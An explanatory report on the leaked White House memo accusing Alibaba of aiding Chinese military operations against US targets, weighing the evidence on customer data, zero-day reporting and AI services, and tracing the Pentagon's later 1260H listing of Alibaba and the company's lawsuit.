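# The reported White House memo accusing Alibaba of aiding Chinese military operations against US targets

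## What the Financial Times reported and where the memo came from

On 14 November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo in which US officials accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of helping the Chinese military act against targets in the United States. Alibaba called the accusation false. The newspaper said it could not verify the claims, and it did not publish the memo. The public therefore knows the memo's contents only from that article and summaries of it by news agencies and websites.

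Alibaba Group, based in Hangzhou, began as an online marketplace. It now runs shopping sites such as Taobao and AliExpress, rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud, and owns about a third of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. It also develops Qwen, a family of AI models. Alibaba releases many Qwen models with open weights, meaning it publishes their trained parameters so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Communist Party.

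### Four claims, mostly in paraphrase

The broadest claim is that Alibaba provides technical support for PLA "operations" against targets in the United States. An early agency version of the story, NDTV's *White House Says Alibaba Is Helping Chinese Military Target US*, puts only "operations" and "top secret" in quotation marks, and the rest appears to be the Financial Times's paraphrase. "Technical support" could mean anything from ordinary cloud servers rented by an army office to help with planning an intrusion. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in the Taipei Times, noted that the Financial Times also pointed to American companies that work with the Pentagon, including Amazon and Microsoft. "Operations" does not necessarily mean hacking, although most readers reasonably took it that way given the rest of the article.

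*Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025), an Agence France-Presse dispatch carried by SpaceDaily, quotes the Financial Times as also reporting that Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data that include "IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records". It is unclear whether the newspaper was itself quoting the memo. An IP address identifies a device's internet connection. Combined with WiFi details, it can show roughly where the device is, and a payment record can link the device to a name, so the combination would be useful to an intelligence service.

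The fuller summaries of the article mention only "customers" without giving their nationality, so the data could belong to Chinese or American users. Trivium China (2025), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, nevertheless wrote of "US user data", and a Ukrainian business outlet mentioned American customers in its headline (Komersant Ukrainian, *The White House accused one of the largest Chinese corporations of leaking*, 2025). Most of Alibaba's customers live in China. PLA access to Chinese shoppers' records would mainly be a matter of domestic surveillance, while access to Americans' records would be a direct concern for US security.

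The phrase "AI-related services" is even harder to pin down, because the summaries use it differently. *White House memo claims Alibaba has China military ties, FT says*, by Sebastian and Shepard of Bloomberg, puts it at the end of the list of customer data, after payment records. *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military in targeting the US* (2025), from the minor Indian site MyInd, is the most detailed of these summaries and separates the two, saying that the PLA gets customer information "along with several AI-related services". *Alibaba enabled Chinese military cyber activity, provided data access, US memo alleges* (2025), from the Indian outlet Firstpost, goes further and says that the PLA had obtained "AI resources". The claim could mean that the PLA can see what customers do with Alibaba's AI products, or that the PLA itself uses Alibaba's AI. These are very different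 accusations, and none of the three summaries mentions Qwen as part of the claim.

Finally, the memo reportedly contains intelligence that Alibaba employees passed knowledge of zero-days to the PLA. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. An attacker who knows of one can break into a system even if its owner has installed every available update. MyInd worded this claim more cautiously than the others, writing that the intelligence "suggests" that "some employees" passed on such knowledge. It is unclear from the summaries whether those employees acted on instructions from the company, under a legal duty, or on their own.

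The memo did not identify what the PLA was targeting in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). Reuters, whose story ran in Hong Kong as The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*, added that the Financial Times had not specified the capabilities or operations involved, or whether Washington planned any response. The summaries also don't describe the evidence or give the number of customers affected. They give no dates for the alleged conduct, so a reader cannot tell whether the officials were describing something current or several years old.

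The newspaper included background on Chinese hacking in general alongside the claims. MyInd reproduced comments by Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, who described "widespread and daily intrusions" by the PLA against US airports, seaports and other infrastructure. It also reproduced a reference to Salt Typhoon, a major breach of American telephone networks. Richard Barrons, a retired British general, said that private companies now hold much of the technology and research that militaries once kept in-house. This background makes it more plausible that the PLA would want what Alibaba has, but none of it shows that Alibaba supplied anything.

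The article's timing also encouraged readers to connect it with another story. A day earlier, the American AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SpaceDaily carried the two stories side by side, but reported no connection between that group and Alibaba.

### From the White House to the newspaper

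The memo is reportedly dated 1 November 2025. Two days earlier, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce in their trade war. MyInd wrote that the memo "was released" right after the meeting, which is misleading because there is no sign that the White House released it. The newspaper's report came two weeks after the date on the memo. It remains unknown who wrote the memo, who received it and what it was for.

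The Financial Times got the memo from a source who has not been publicly named. Agence France-Presse described the memo as "provided to the newspaper", and Alibaba, in its reply to the newspaper, referred to intelligence "leaked by your source". "Leak" is the usual word and probably the right one, but it implies that the source lacked permission. Governments sometimes deliberately give documents to reporters without attribution, which can look the same to outsiders.

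The memo reportedly includes intelligence that was once top secret and that officials had since declassified. "Top secret" is the highest of the three US classification levels, for information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Declassifying information lifts the restriction on sharing it but does not oblige anyone to publish it. Officials may declassify a finding so that they can share it with Congress, an ally or a company, and never release it to the public. They can also declassify a conclusion while keeping secret the intercept or informant behind it, which would leave even someone who had read the memo with little to test it against. The reports describe the intelligence in the memo as declassified, which leaves open how officials had marked the memo as a whole.

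The White House declined to comment, according to the Reuters story in The Standard, and so did the CIA, according to MyInd. An unnamed US official told the Financial Times that the administration "takes these threats very seriously" and was working "day and night" to reduce the risks from cyber intrusions that use "untrusted vendors". As summarized, the remark neither named Alibaba nor vouched for any claim in the memo, though it is often read as confirmation. It could equally have answered a question about Huawei. However, an official who believed the memo was fake could easily have said so, and as far as the reports show, this one did not.

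It seems likely, then, that the memo is real. Alibaba's own response points the same way: the company called the claims "complete nonsense" and "completely false", and attacked the motives of whoever passed them on, but in neither statement did it call the document a forgery. (It also left unanswered the newspaper's question whether it had ever had any relationship with the PLA.)

A genuine memo can still be wrong. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced an estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In the Alibaba case, errors could have entered at several points. An intelligence source may have been mistaken or lied. An analyst may have read too much into a fragment, or the memo may have left out the analyst's caveats, as easily happens in a short paper. The Financial Times then paraphrased the memo, and other outlets paraphrased the Financial Times.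 The newspaper said it could not independently verify the claims. That statement concerns the early steps, which matter most. Its reporters could judge whether they had a White House document, but they had no means of checking what the PLA had received from Alibaba.

### Why someone might have passed it on

Within hours, Alibaba called the article a "malicious PR operation" by a "rogue voice" who wanted to damage the truce Trump had just agreed with Beijing. The wording shrewdly placed Alibaba on the president's side and the leaker against him. The alleged motive is credible, but it has no bearing on whether the claims are true, because someone who wants to wreck a trade deal would do better with accurate intelligence than with a story that might be disproved.

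Michael Hirson, head of China research at the New York firm 22V Research, offered a milder version of the same idea. He told Thorbecke that China hawks, who favour confronting Beijing over bargaining with it, had lost influence over the previous few months and that this might partly explain the leak. There is decent evidence that they were losing ground. Six weeks before the article appeared, Bloomberg's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump’s Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025) described their fear of losing influence inside the administration as Trump pursued a trade pact. Semafor's *Trump is poised to end Washington’s Decade of the China Hawks*, an opinion piece about the thaw, announced the end of an era that had begun with Trump's first election. Truthdig's *Trump vs. His China Hawks* named two of the people Trump had pushed aside, former national security adviser Mike Waltz and his deputy,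 Alex Wong. Neither the article nor anyone quoted in it connects Waltz or Wong with the memo.

People who lose an argument inside a government often take it to the press, and a memo written two days after the truce would be a natural one to leak. Later events fit this pattern. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, hawks in the administration again worked to undercut the case for closer relations. Their measures included sanctions on Chinese firms and a White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that made accusations against Chinese entities. That memo is separate from the one about Alibaba. The case is still circumstantial, because it shows only that one group had a reason to leak, and many people in Washington had a reason to leak something about China that autumn.

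Another, simpler possibility is that officials who had read the intelligence thought the threat was real and wanted Americans to know about it. The truce makes this somewhat more plausible, because if it had made sanctions on a company of Alibaba's size unlikely for a year, publicity was one of the few tools left. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) later revealed that the deputy defense secretary had told Congress in a letter on 7 October, before the truce, that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that aid the Chinese military. "Rogue voice" therefore seems too narrow a description of the people in government who distrusted the company, even if only one of them spoke to a reporter.

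The two accounts are compatible, since a hawk who leaks the memo to damage a trade deal may also believe all of it, and most presumably would. An officially approved leak seems less likely because Thorbecke described "radio silence" from the White House after the article, with no sanctions and no addition to a trade blacklist, which would be odd if the administration were preparing the public for action. Some observers instead pointed to Alibaba's success in AI, and Trivium China asked whether Washington wanted a reason to go after companies that give away their models. The sidelined hawks seem the best guess for why the memo became public, but that doesn't establish whether its contents are true.

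### The market and the retelling

Alibaba's US-listed shares fell on 14 November, before anyone could check the memo's claims. They rose above $162 in the morning, then dropped to around $151 and closed at $153.80, according to Luo Yunmei (羅昀玫) of the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. That was a fall of 3.78%, steeper than that of Chinese shares in general. Many reports give 4.2%, a figure Reuters took while the market was still open. On Monday 17 November, Hong Kong's main index lost 0.71%, with technology companies among the fallers, according to finanzen.at's *No Help Yet For Hong Kong Stock Market* (2025). Alibaba's shares recovered part of their loss over that week, Thorbecke wrote, and analysts at Citigroup advised clients to buy. They argued that Alibaba would not risk its reputation or its duty to shareholders. This argument from incentives assumes that the company is free to refuse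 the PLA.

Alibaba's share price fell by less than 4%, a modest drop for such a serious accusation. This suggests that investors saw some risk of US penalties but did not expect them soon. The drop is weak evidence of whether the claims are true, since traders were relying on the same article as everyone else.

Some outlets dropped the story's qualifications as it spread. Bloomberg kept two of them in its headline, "claims" and "FT says". The Standard's headline begins "White House says", although its story ends with the White House declining to comment. *Angry White House accuses Alibaba of helping Chinese army to target US*, from the trade site TelecomLive, gives no source for the anger. The last two headlines present a document that someone gave to a newspaper as a public statement by the US government, which had made no such statement. Firstpost made a subtler mistake when it reported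 that officials were "unable to verify every element" of the intelligence. Agence France-Presse reported that the Financial Times could not verify the claims. Firstpost's version implies that the government had partly checked the intelligence and was candid about the rest, which nothing in the other accounts supports.

On 17 November the House Select Committee on China, which investigates Chinese influence and has long pressed for action against Alibaba, issued a press release that went further than the news coverage. *Moolenaar* (2025) describes the article as "detailing how Alibaba works with China's military". It says Alibaba "lets the PLA access data" on customers and WiFi networks, and "turns over cybersecurity exploits" for attacks on American infrastructure and companies. It does not mention the memo, the newspaper's caveat or Alibaba's denial. It also strengthens the zero-day claim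 by replacing "some employees" with the company, and knowledge of flaws with exploits, which are working methods for breaking in. The committee's use of the article is also somewhat circular. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, had given the Financial Times a comment for the article, and the committee then cited the article in support of a position he had held since at least May, when he called for US stock exchanges to delist Alibaba.

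A month later Senator Rick Scott of Florida used the same material in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. The letter (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025) lists the customer data, the AI-related services and the zero-days, and Scott argued that "these descriptions alone" appeared to satisfy the legal definition of a Chinese military company. Although Scott had every incentive to cite the strongest evidence available, the letter's footnotes cite only the Financial Times article for the memo. Bloomberg also relied on the newspaper's report in late November, when its story in The Edge Singapore referred to a memo "first reported by the Financial Times".

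No official appears to have confirmed or disavowed the memo since, and no public copy seems to have surfaced. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited the company's affiliation with China's industry ministry, a different allegation from those the Financial Times had described.

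## The denials and the public evidence on each allegation

Alibaba denied the claims twice. Before publication, it told the Financial Times that claims "purportedly based on US intelligence" were "complete nonsense" and an attempt "to manipulate public opinion and malign Alibaba", according to MyInd. After the article came out, it called "the assertions and innuendos in the article" completely false. The second denial is slightly broader, because "innuendos" also covers anything the newspaper implied. Read literally, both denials cover the allegations about customer data, zero-days and technical support. But Alibaba did not address these individually in either statement, or give any information an outsider could check, such as the number of demands for data it receives from Chinese authorities.

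Alibaba reportedly did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it had ever had any relationship with the PLA. Its silence is weak evidence of one, because a company that rents servers to customers all over China would struggle to rule out ever having served an army office, and a careful lawyer would advise it not to make that claim. Alibaba came closer to answering in June 2026, when it sued the Pentagon, arguing that its operations are commercial and unconnected to China's military (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). A spokesperson also denied that it was part of any "military-civil fusion strategy", China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces (Global Times, 2026, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*).

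The Chinese government's denials are narrower than they sound. Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the embassy in Washington, called the accusations groundless and said that China opposes all forms of cyberattack, according to The Standard. In a statement on X quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, he added that Beijing would never require anyone to collect or provide "data located in foreign countries in violation of local laws". When a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry about the accusations on 17 November, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the company had already responded and that China had never asked any company to "collect or store data against laws" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2025*).

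The embassy's promise covers only data held abroad. Mao's has no such limit, but it refers only to collecting and storing data, not to handing it over, and it doesn't specify which country's laws apply. If Chinese police lawfully demanded records about an American from a server in Hangzhou, they would break neither promise.

### Customer data

No public evidence appears to show Alibaba giving customer records to the PLA. Chinese law is public, however, and most public argument about this allegation is about what that law allows.

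Article 7 of the People's Republic of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate" with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) describes the powers that back this requirement. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help, Article 16 lets their officers question people and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them commandeer communications equipment and buildings. Tanner found no procedure for halting an improper demand or suing over one. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish brief on the law's consequences for companies, notes that the law covers military intelligence bodies as well as civilian ones.

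The 2021 Data Security Law covers data more specifically but supports the memo's claim less. Article 35, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires organizations to cooperate when "public security authorities and national security authorities" obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. These are the police and the civilian security service, and the article does not name the PLA. It also requires "strict approval procedures". Under Article 48, a company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000).

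Alibaba could easily afford that, but it has better reasons to comply. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market debut two days before trading, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in an antitrust case. Neither action concerned intelligence, but both showed the company that Beijing could seriously harm its business.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the intelligence law reaches. Tanner saw it as a shift from stopping spies to making citizens and companies help with spying. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, who edits the site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that the article may never have been meant to make people gather information, and that the law penalizes only obstructing intelligence work. Tanner had already pointed out, however, that the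 law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help.

Even the drafting history can be read two ways. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text has only "organizations". Tanner saw the change as a softening, while Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word to cover every kind of body. Carlsson's reading seems better, since a company is an organization in any ordinary sense of the word.

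The law's reach abroad matters more for American customers. When Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker, faced the same suspicion in 2018, it produced a legal opinion that the law did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries or their staff outside China. Carlsson disagrees, arguing that nothing in the text stops the law from covering a whole corporate group and that a Chinese parent can instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate. The Data Security Law applies mainly within China, so its Article 35 is a weaker basis for demanding records kept on a server in the United States.

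The two camps disagree less about what would happen in practice than they seem to. Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. Carlsson agrees, and attributes this more to power and custom than to any statute. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Alibaba would hand over data held in China if a Chinese agency insisted. Reading the law cannot establish whether an agency has insisted, whose records it sought, or whether the PLA received them.

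Members of Congress often treat Beijing's power over Chinese companies as sufficient grounds for concern. In September 2025, seven weeks before the date on the memo, leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) and the Homeland Security Committee sent a bipartisan letter to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. They wanted Alibaba, an Olympic sponsor until 2028, kept away from infrastructure and security information at the Los Angeles Games. They cited no Chinese statute and based their argument on the Communist Party's influence over Chinese companies. John Moolenaar, one of the signers, made a legal argument to the Financial Times in November, saying that Chinese companies answer to national laws that override customer protections elsewhere.

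The letter also alleges actual conduct, but its footnotes offer little support. It says Alibaba "appears to have partnered with Chinese military firms on surveillance and weapons development", citing a 2015 Forbes article whose title describes a venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, to provide positioning services using BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. Positioning has military uses, but providing it is very different from developing weapons. The letter cites a 2020 Foreign Policy article for its claim that Alibaba helped process data for Chinese intelligence agencies. That would be closer to what the memo alleges, although processing data for an agency is different from giving it one's own customers' records.

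Their best precedent comes from France, where Guillaume Poupard, then head of the country's cybersecurity agency, confirmed a "fight" to keep Alibaba away from sensitive systems for the 2024 Paris Games. The French also insisted that Olympic data stay under French jurisdiction. This was a sensible precaution, since a government choosing a supplier can act on what the supplier might have to do, but the memo reportedly makes a claim about what Alibaba has already done.

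Two Chinese laws make that claim hard to test from outside, so Alibaba's denials are little evidence either way. The intelligence law requires anyone who knows of intelligence work to keep it secret, so a company that had cooperated could not admit it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so even an innocent Alibaba could not freely open its records there to American prosecutors to clear itself.

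### Zero-days and the Log4j case

The claim that employees passed zero-days to the PLA has more related public evidence, because China built a formal system for collecting software flaws. Three agencies issued the system's rules in July 2021, effective that September. Duan and Xie (2021), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has overall supervision of such flaws.

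A company that discovers a flaw in one of its products must first verify it and take immediate measures. If the flaw is in a component that someone else made, the company must notify that supplier at once. It then has two days to report the flaw to MIIT, according to the law firm Garrigues. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widespread that harm could be. MIIT shares the information with other state bodies through its database. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still describes the two-day deadline as current.

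The two-day deadline for reporting flaws to MIIT matters because writing, testing and distributing a fix often takes weeks, so many flaws are still zero-days when they reach the ministry. The rules also allow someone who finds a flaw to tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but no other overseas organization or individual, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021).

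Such a database can help defenders, since a ministry that knows of a flaw early can warn hospitals and power companies. But Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand*, the main study of the rules, that MIIT also shares the reports with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further and concludes that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* estimates that China likely holds one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. That estimate seems to be inferred from how the system works, since outsiders cannot count the reserve.

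Alibaba encountered the rules itself within three months. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and in 2021 a huge number of business systems and websites used it. Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba Cloud's security team, found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. On 24 November 2021, Chen reported this to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December, and attackers were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

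MIIT said it had learned of the flaw from other organizations on 9 December. Later that month, the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud responded that it had not at first realized how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

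Despite the penalty, it is not clear that Alibaba broke the rules. According to Vumetric's summary, anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. But Article 6, as reproduced in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only encourages organizations and individuals who find flaws in other people's products to report them to the maker. If Alibaba only found the flaw, Chen did what the rules recommend. If its own cloud products contained Log4j, as they very probably did, the two-day deadline also applied. The suspended partnership was also a light punishment, closer to a public reprimand than a fine.

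The case is evidence both for and against the memo's claim. It supports the idea that the Chinese state expects early access to what Alibaba's researchers find and will embarrass the company when it doesn't get it. After December 2021, any sensible manager at Alibaba Cloud would have made sure that the next serious flaw reached MIIT on time. But in the one well-documented instance, an Alibaba employee reported an extremely valuable zero-day to the Americans who could fix it, and the company apparently did not tell its own government for about two weeks, which is the reverse of what someone supplying flaws to the PLA would have done.

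The memo's reported wording also doesn't match the official system well. Under the rules, a company reports to MIIT and the information goes on to the civilian security service, whereas the memo reportedly describes employees passing knowledge to the military. One explanation is that the intelligence concerned lawful reports to MIIT, which someone then summarized in a phrase about the PLA. It is also plausible that employees passed knowledge to the military privately. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* describes a Chinese espionage system that depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers, and Alibaba's security teams would be an obvious place to look for them. Such a person would not need the company's permission, because Article 7 of the intelligence law binds citizens as well as organizations. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023),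 a US agency, has warned that Chinese laws may compel even the Chinese staff of American companies to assist.

Alibaba very likely passes some knowledge of flaws to the Chinese state, because the rules require it. No public evidence beyond the memo supports the more damaging allegation that employees give this knowledge directly to the PLA.

### AI services and technical support

The PLA buys from civilian technology companies. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to the same congressional commission, Lin (2026) cites a September 2025 study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as evidence that firms outside the traditional defense industry increasingly take part in the PLA's AI work. Lin adds that cloud companies can serve as "access pathways" for the state without formally belonging to the military. Both points are about Chinese companies in general, so they make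 a link between Alibaba and the PLA more likely but don't establish one.

Little public evidence names Alibaba's products. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders (notices inviting bids) from that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a rival Chinese AI company, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen tender does not establish that Alibaba sold the PLA anything, because a contractor can download an open-weight Qwen model and build a product on it without Alibaba's knowledge. Public tenders are also an incomplete record, since the PLA can keep its most sensitive purchases off public sites.

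More tenders would not be enough to prove the memo's allegation. An army hospital that rents storage from Alibaba Cloud is a military customer, and so is a supply depot that uses a chatbot to sort invoices. The memo reportedly makes the much more serious allegation that Alibaba provided technical support for operations against targets in the United States. Proving that would require evidence that Alibaba supplied a unit that carries out such operations and that the service contributed to them. Blaming the company would also require evidence that it knew. Hackers rent servers from ordinary cloud companies under false names. If American intelligence traced a PLA intrusion to an Alibaba server, an official might describe this as support, though Alibaba may not have known who the customer was.

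Western governments have made such accusations publicly in other cases. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers, some of them linked to i-Soon, a company that sold stolen data to Chinese state customers. That August, Britain and its allies named three China-based technology companies that they said had enabled a global hacking campaign, and Alibaba was not among them. No comparable public case against Alibaba seems to exist, though officials may have reasons for not making one, for example to protect a source or a trade truce.

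Alibaba's defenders can also point to the United States. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, under a program with "warfighting" in its name. Few Americans would say that Amazon is attacking China by providing this service. If the memo's "technical support" means that the PLA rents computing power, Alibaba would be doing what its American competitors do openly and on a large scale. The American government also wants zero-days from private researchers. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, calls them a "strategic resource" and asks whether the United States can acquire enough of them to match China. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, reports that study's conclusion that the United States needs to strengthen its own supply.

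The usual reply is that American companies can refuse. Tanner points out that China's intelligence law does not mention lawsuits, while companies have brought many cases in US federal courts against demands for information. In 2016 Apple publicly defied a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba publicly defying the Ministry of State Security. American software companies also have no general duty to report unpatched flaws to the government within two days.

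This reply is mostly right, although it makes the American system look somewhat better than it is. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that US intelligence had obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies under secret orders, which the companies could not openly discuss. Foreign governments reached much the same conclusion about American cloud services as the US government now has about Alibaba's. The comparison is a fair response to the view that having an army as a customer is damning in itself, but it does not address the claims about customer data and zero-days, which would be serious whatever Amazon sells to the Pentagon.

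## The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and the restrictions that followed

The US government has never publicly endorsed the memo's claims. Its main public step against Alibaba over military ties is the Pentagon's listing of the company, which does not require proof that a company helped the PLA act against anyone.

### Who qualifies as a "Chinese military company"

Section 1260H of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2021 requires the secretary of defense to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. In practice, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, decides which companies go on it, according to the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

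To be listed, a company must provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export, and it must operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Alibaba does both. The Pentagon must also show that the company either is tied to certain Chinese state bodies or contributes to China's defense industry through military-civil fusion. The state bodies include the PLA, the security services, MIIT and SASAC, which holds the central government's shares in state-owned companies. Affiliation with MIIT can also make a company a military-civil fusion contributor.

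The weakest tie that counts is being "affiliated with" one of these bodies. Congress added those words in December 2024 and defined them as "in close formal or informal association", as a federal judge explained in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). Before that, this part of the test required a company to be owned or controlled by such a body, or to act on its behalf. O'Keeffe (2026) writes in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* that, given China's military-civil fusion policy, the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence.

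### What a listing does

Listing is not a formal sanction. It freezes no assets, and Americans can still buy Alibaba's shares, shop on its sites and rent its servers. Section 1237 of the 1999 defense act, an older law, let the president use emergency economic powers against Chinese military companies, while Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish a list of them, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. Congress has since attached restrictions to the list through other laws.

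Two of these restrictions concern what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026, Section 805 of the 2024 defense act has barred it from signing, renewing or extending a contract with a listed company or a business that company controls. From 30 June 2027, the ban will also cover goods and services that a listed company produced but someone else sells. Components are exempt, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), so a contractor could still sell the Pentagon a machine containing a listed company's part. It is less clear how the exception would apply to software or cloud services. Alibaba presumably sells the Pentagon little or nothing, so the 2027 rule matters more, because it gives American contractors a reason to avoid the company's products.

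A restriction on lobbying hurt Alibaba fastest. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4663, the Pentagon may not do business with a company whose lobbyists also represent a listed one. The rule took effect on 30 June 2026, and lobbying firms with defense clients dropped Alibaba to keep those clients. Alibaba told the court that all of its registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, had withdrawn their registrations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

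Since March 2026, Pentagon guidance has also barred universities from using Pentagon money for basic research with listed companies or on their equipment, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The bigger worry for shareholders is Section 8531 of the 2026 defense act, which gives the president two years to report to Congress on whether any listed company belongs on a separate Treasury list. Americans may not trade the shares of companies on that list. The law requires only a report, but a Treasury listing would do Alibaba far more damage than losing access to Pentagon contracts, since it never had any.

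### From Feinberg's letter to the June list

On 7 October 2025, Feinberg wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees that Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and several other companies should be on the list. The letter came 25 days before the reported date of the White House memo and more than five weeks before the Financial Times article. WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company named in the letter, met Pentagon officials that November to argue against being listed, unaware that Feinberg had already told Congress it should be.

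The updated list, which included Alibaba, appeared on the Federal Register's website on 13 February 2026, and the Pentagon had it taken down about an hour later. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reported at the time that the withdrawal was unexplained. According to O'Keeffe, White House security officials objected because the Pentagon had dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, which might suggest that Washington no longer saw them as a threat. A senior White House official called the Pentagon to complain. This seems to have been the reason for the withdrawal, though it had looked like an attempt to protect Trump's planned trip to China. Nothing in O'Keeffe's account suggests that anyone objected to listing Alibaba.

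The Pentagon published the list again on 8 June 2026, less than a month after Trump met Xi in Beijing. The new version restored the two chipmakers but otherwise changed little. It named 188 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Alibaba's US-traded shares were down about 1% that afternoon, less than on the day of the Financial Times article. Investors had had almost four months to prepare, and most of them probably understood that the immediate legal effects were small.

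### The stated grounds and the memo

The Pentagon justified Alibaba's listing in two sentences, writing that the company is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and that it is a military-civil fusion contributor "because it is affiliated with MIIT". The Pentagon didn't explain either affiliation in the notice, and it used identical wording for Baidu and for SenseTime, another AI company. This suggests officials were applying a general view of large Chinese technology companies, although they may have had more specific evidence.

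These grounds differ greatly from the memo's reported claims about customer data, zero-days and support for PLA operations, and the notice mentions neither those claims nor the memo. The Pentagon alleged closer military or intelligence ties for other companies in the same document. It listed Tencent as indirectly affiliated with the PLA, the router maker TP-Link Technologies as directly affiliated with it, and the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. If the Pentagon had evidence that Alibaba was helping the PLA act against American targets, and was willing to rely on it in public, PLA affiliation would have been the obvious ground for listing the company.

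The Pentagon may have been unwilling to publish sensitive evidence. The law requires it to give Congress both classified and public versions of the list, so officials could have left such evidence out of the public notice. The ground involving China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) overlaps slightly with the zero-day claim, because Chinese companies must report software flaws to that ministry, but the Pentagon did not cite flaw reporting.

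No public evidence shows that the memo caused the listing, and the timing makes this less likely, since Feinberg had reached the same conclusion before the memo's reported date. The two documents could still draw on some of the same intelligence. The newspaper's article may also have added political pressure; Senator Rick Scott used it in December 2025 to argue for listing Alibaba. Press accounts of Alibaba's lawsuit and the court's orders do not connect the listing with the memo either. The government produced its administrative record, the file of material behind the decision, on 30 July 2026. If the intelligence described in the memo played a part, the evidence should be in that file or a classified supplement to it.

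### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba and its US subsidiary sued the Pentagon on 23 June 2026 in federal court in San Jose, California. They argue that the listing violates the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or lack adequate evidence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, they also argue that the listing violates the Fifth Amendment because the law is too vague and Alibaba had no fair chance to respond. Their First Amendment claim concerns free speech and the lobbying rule.

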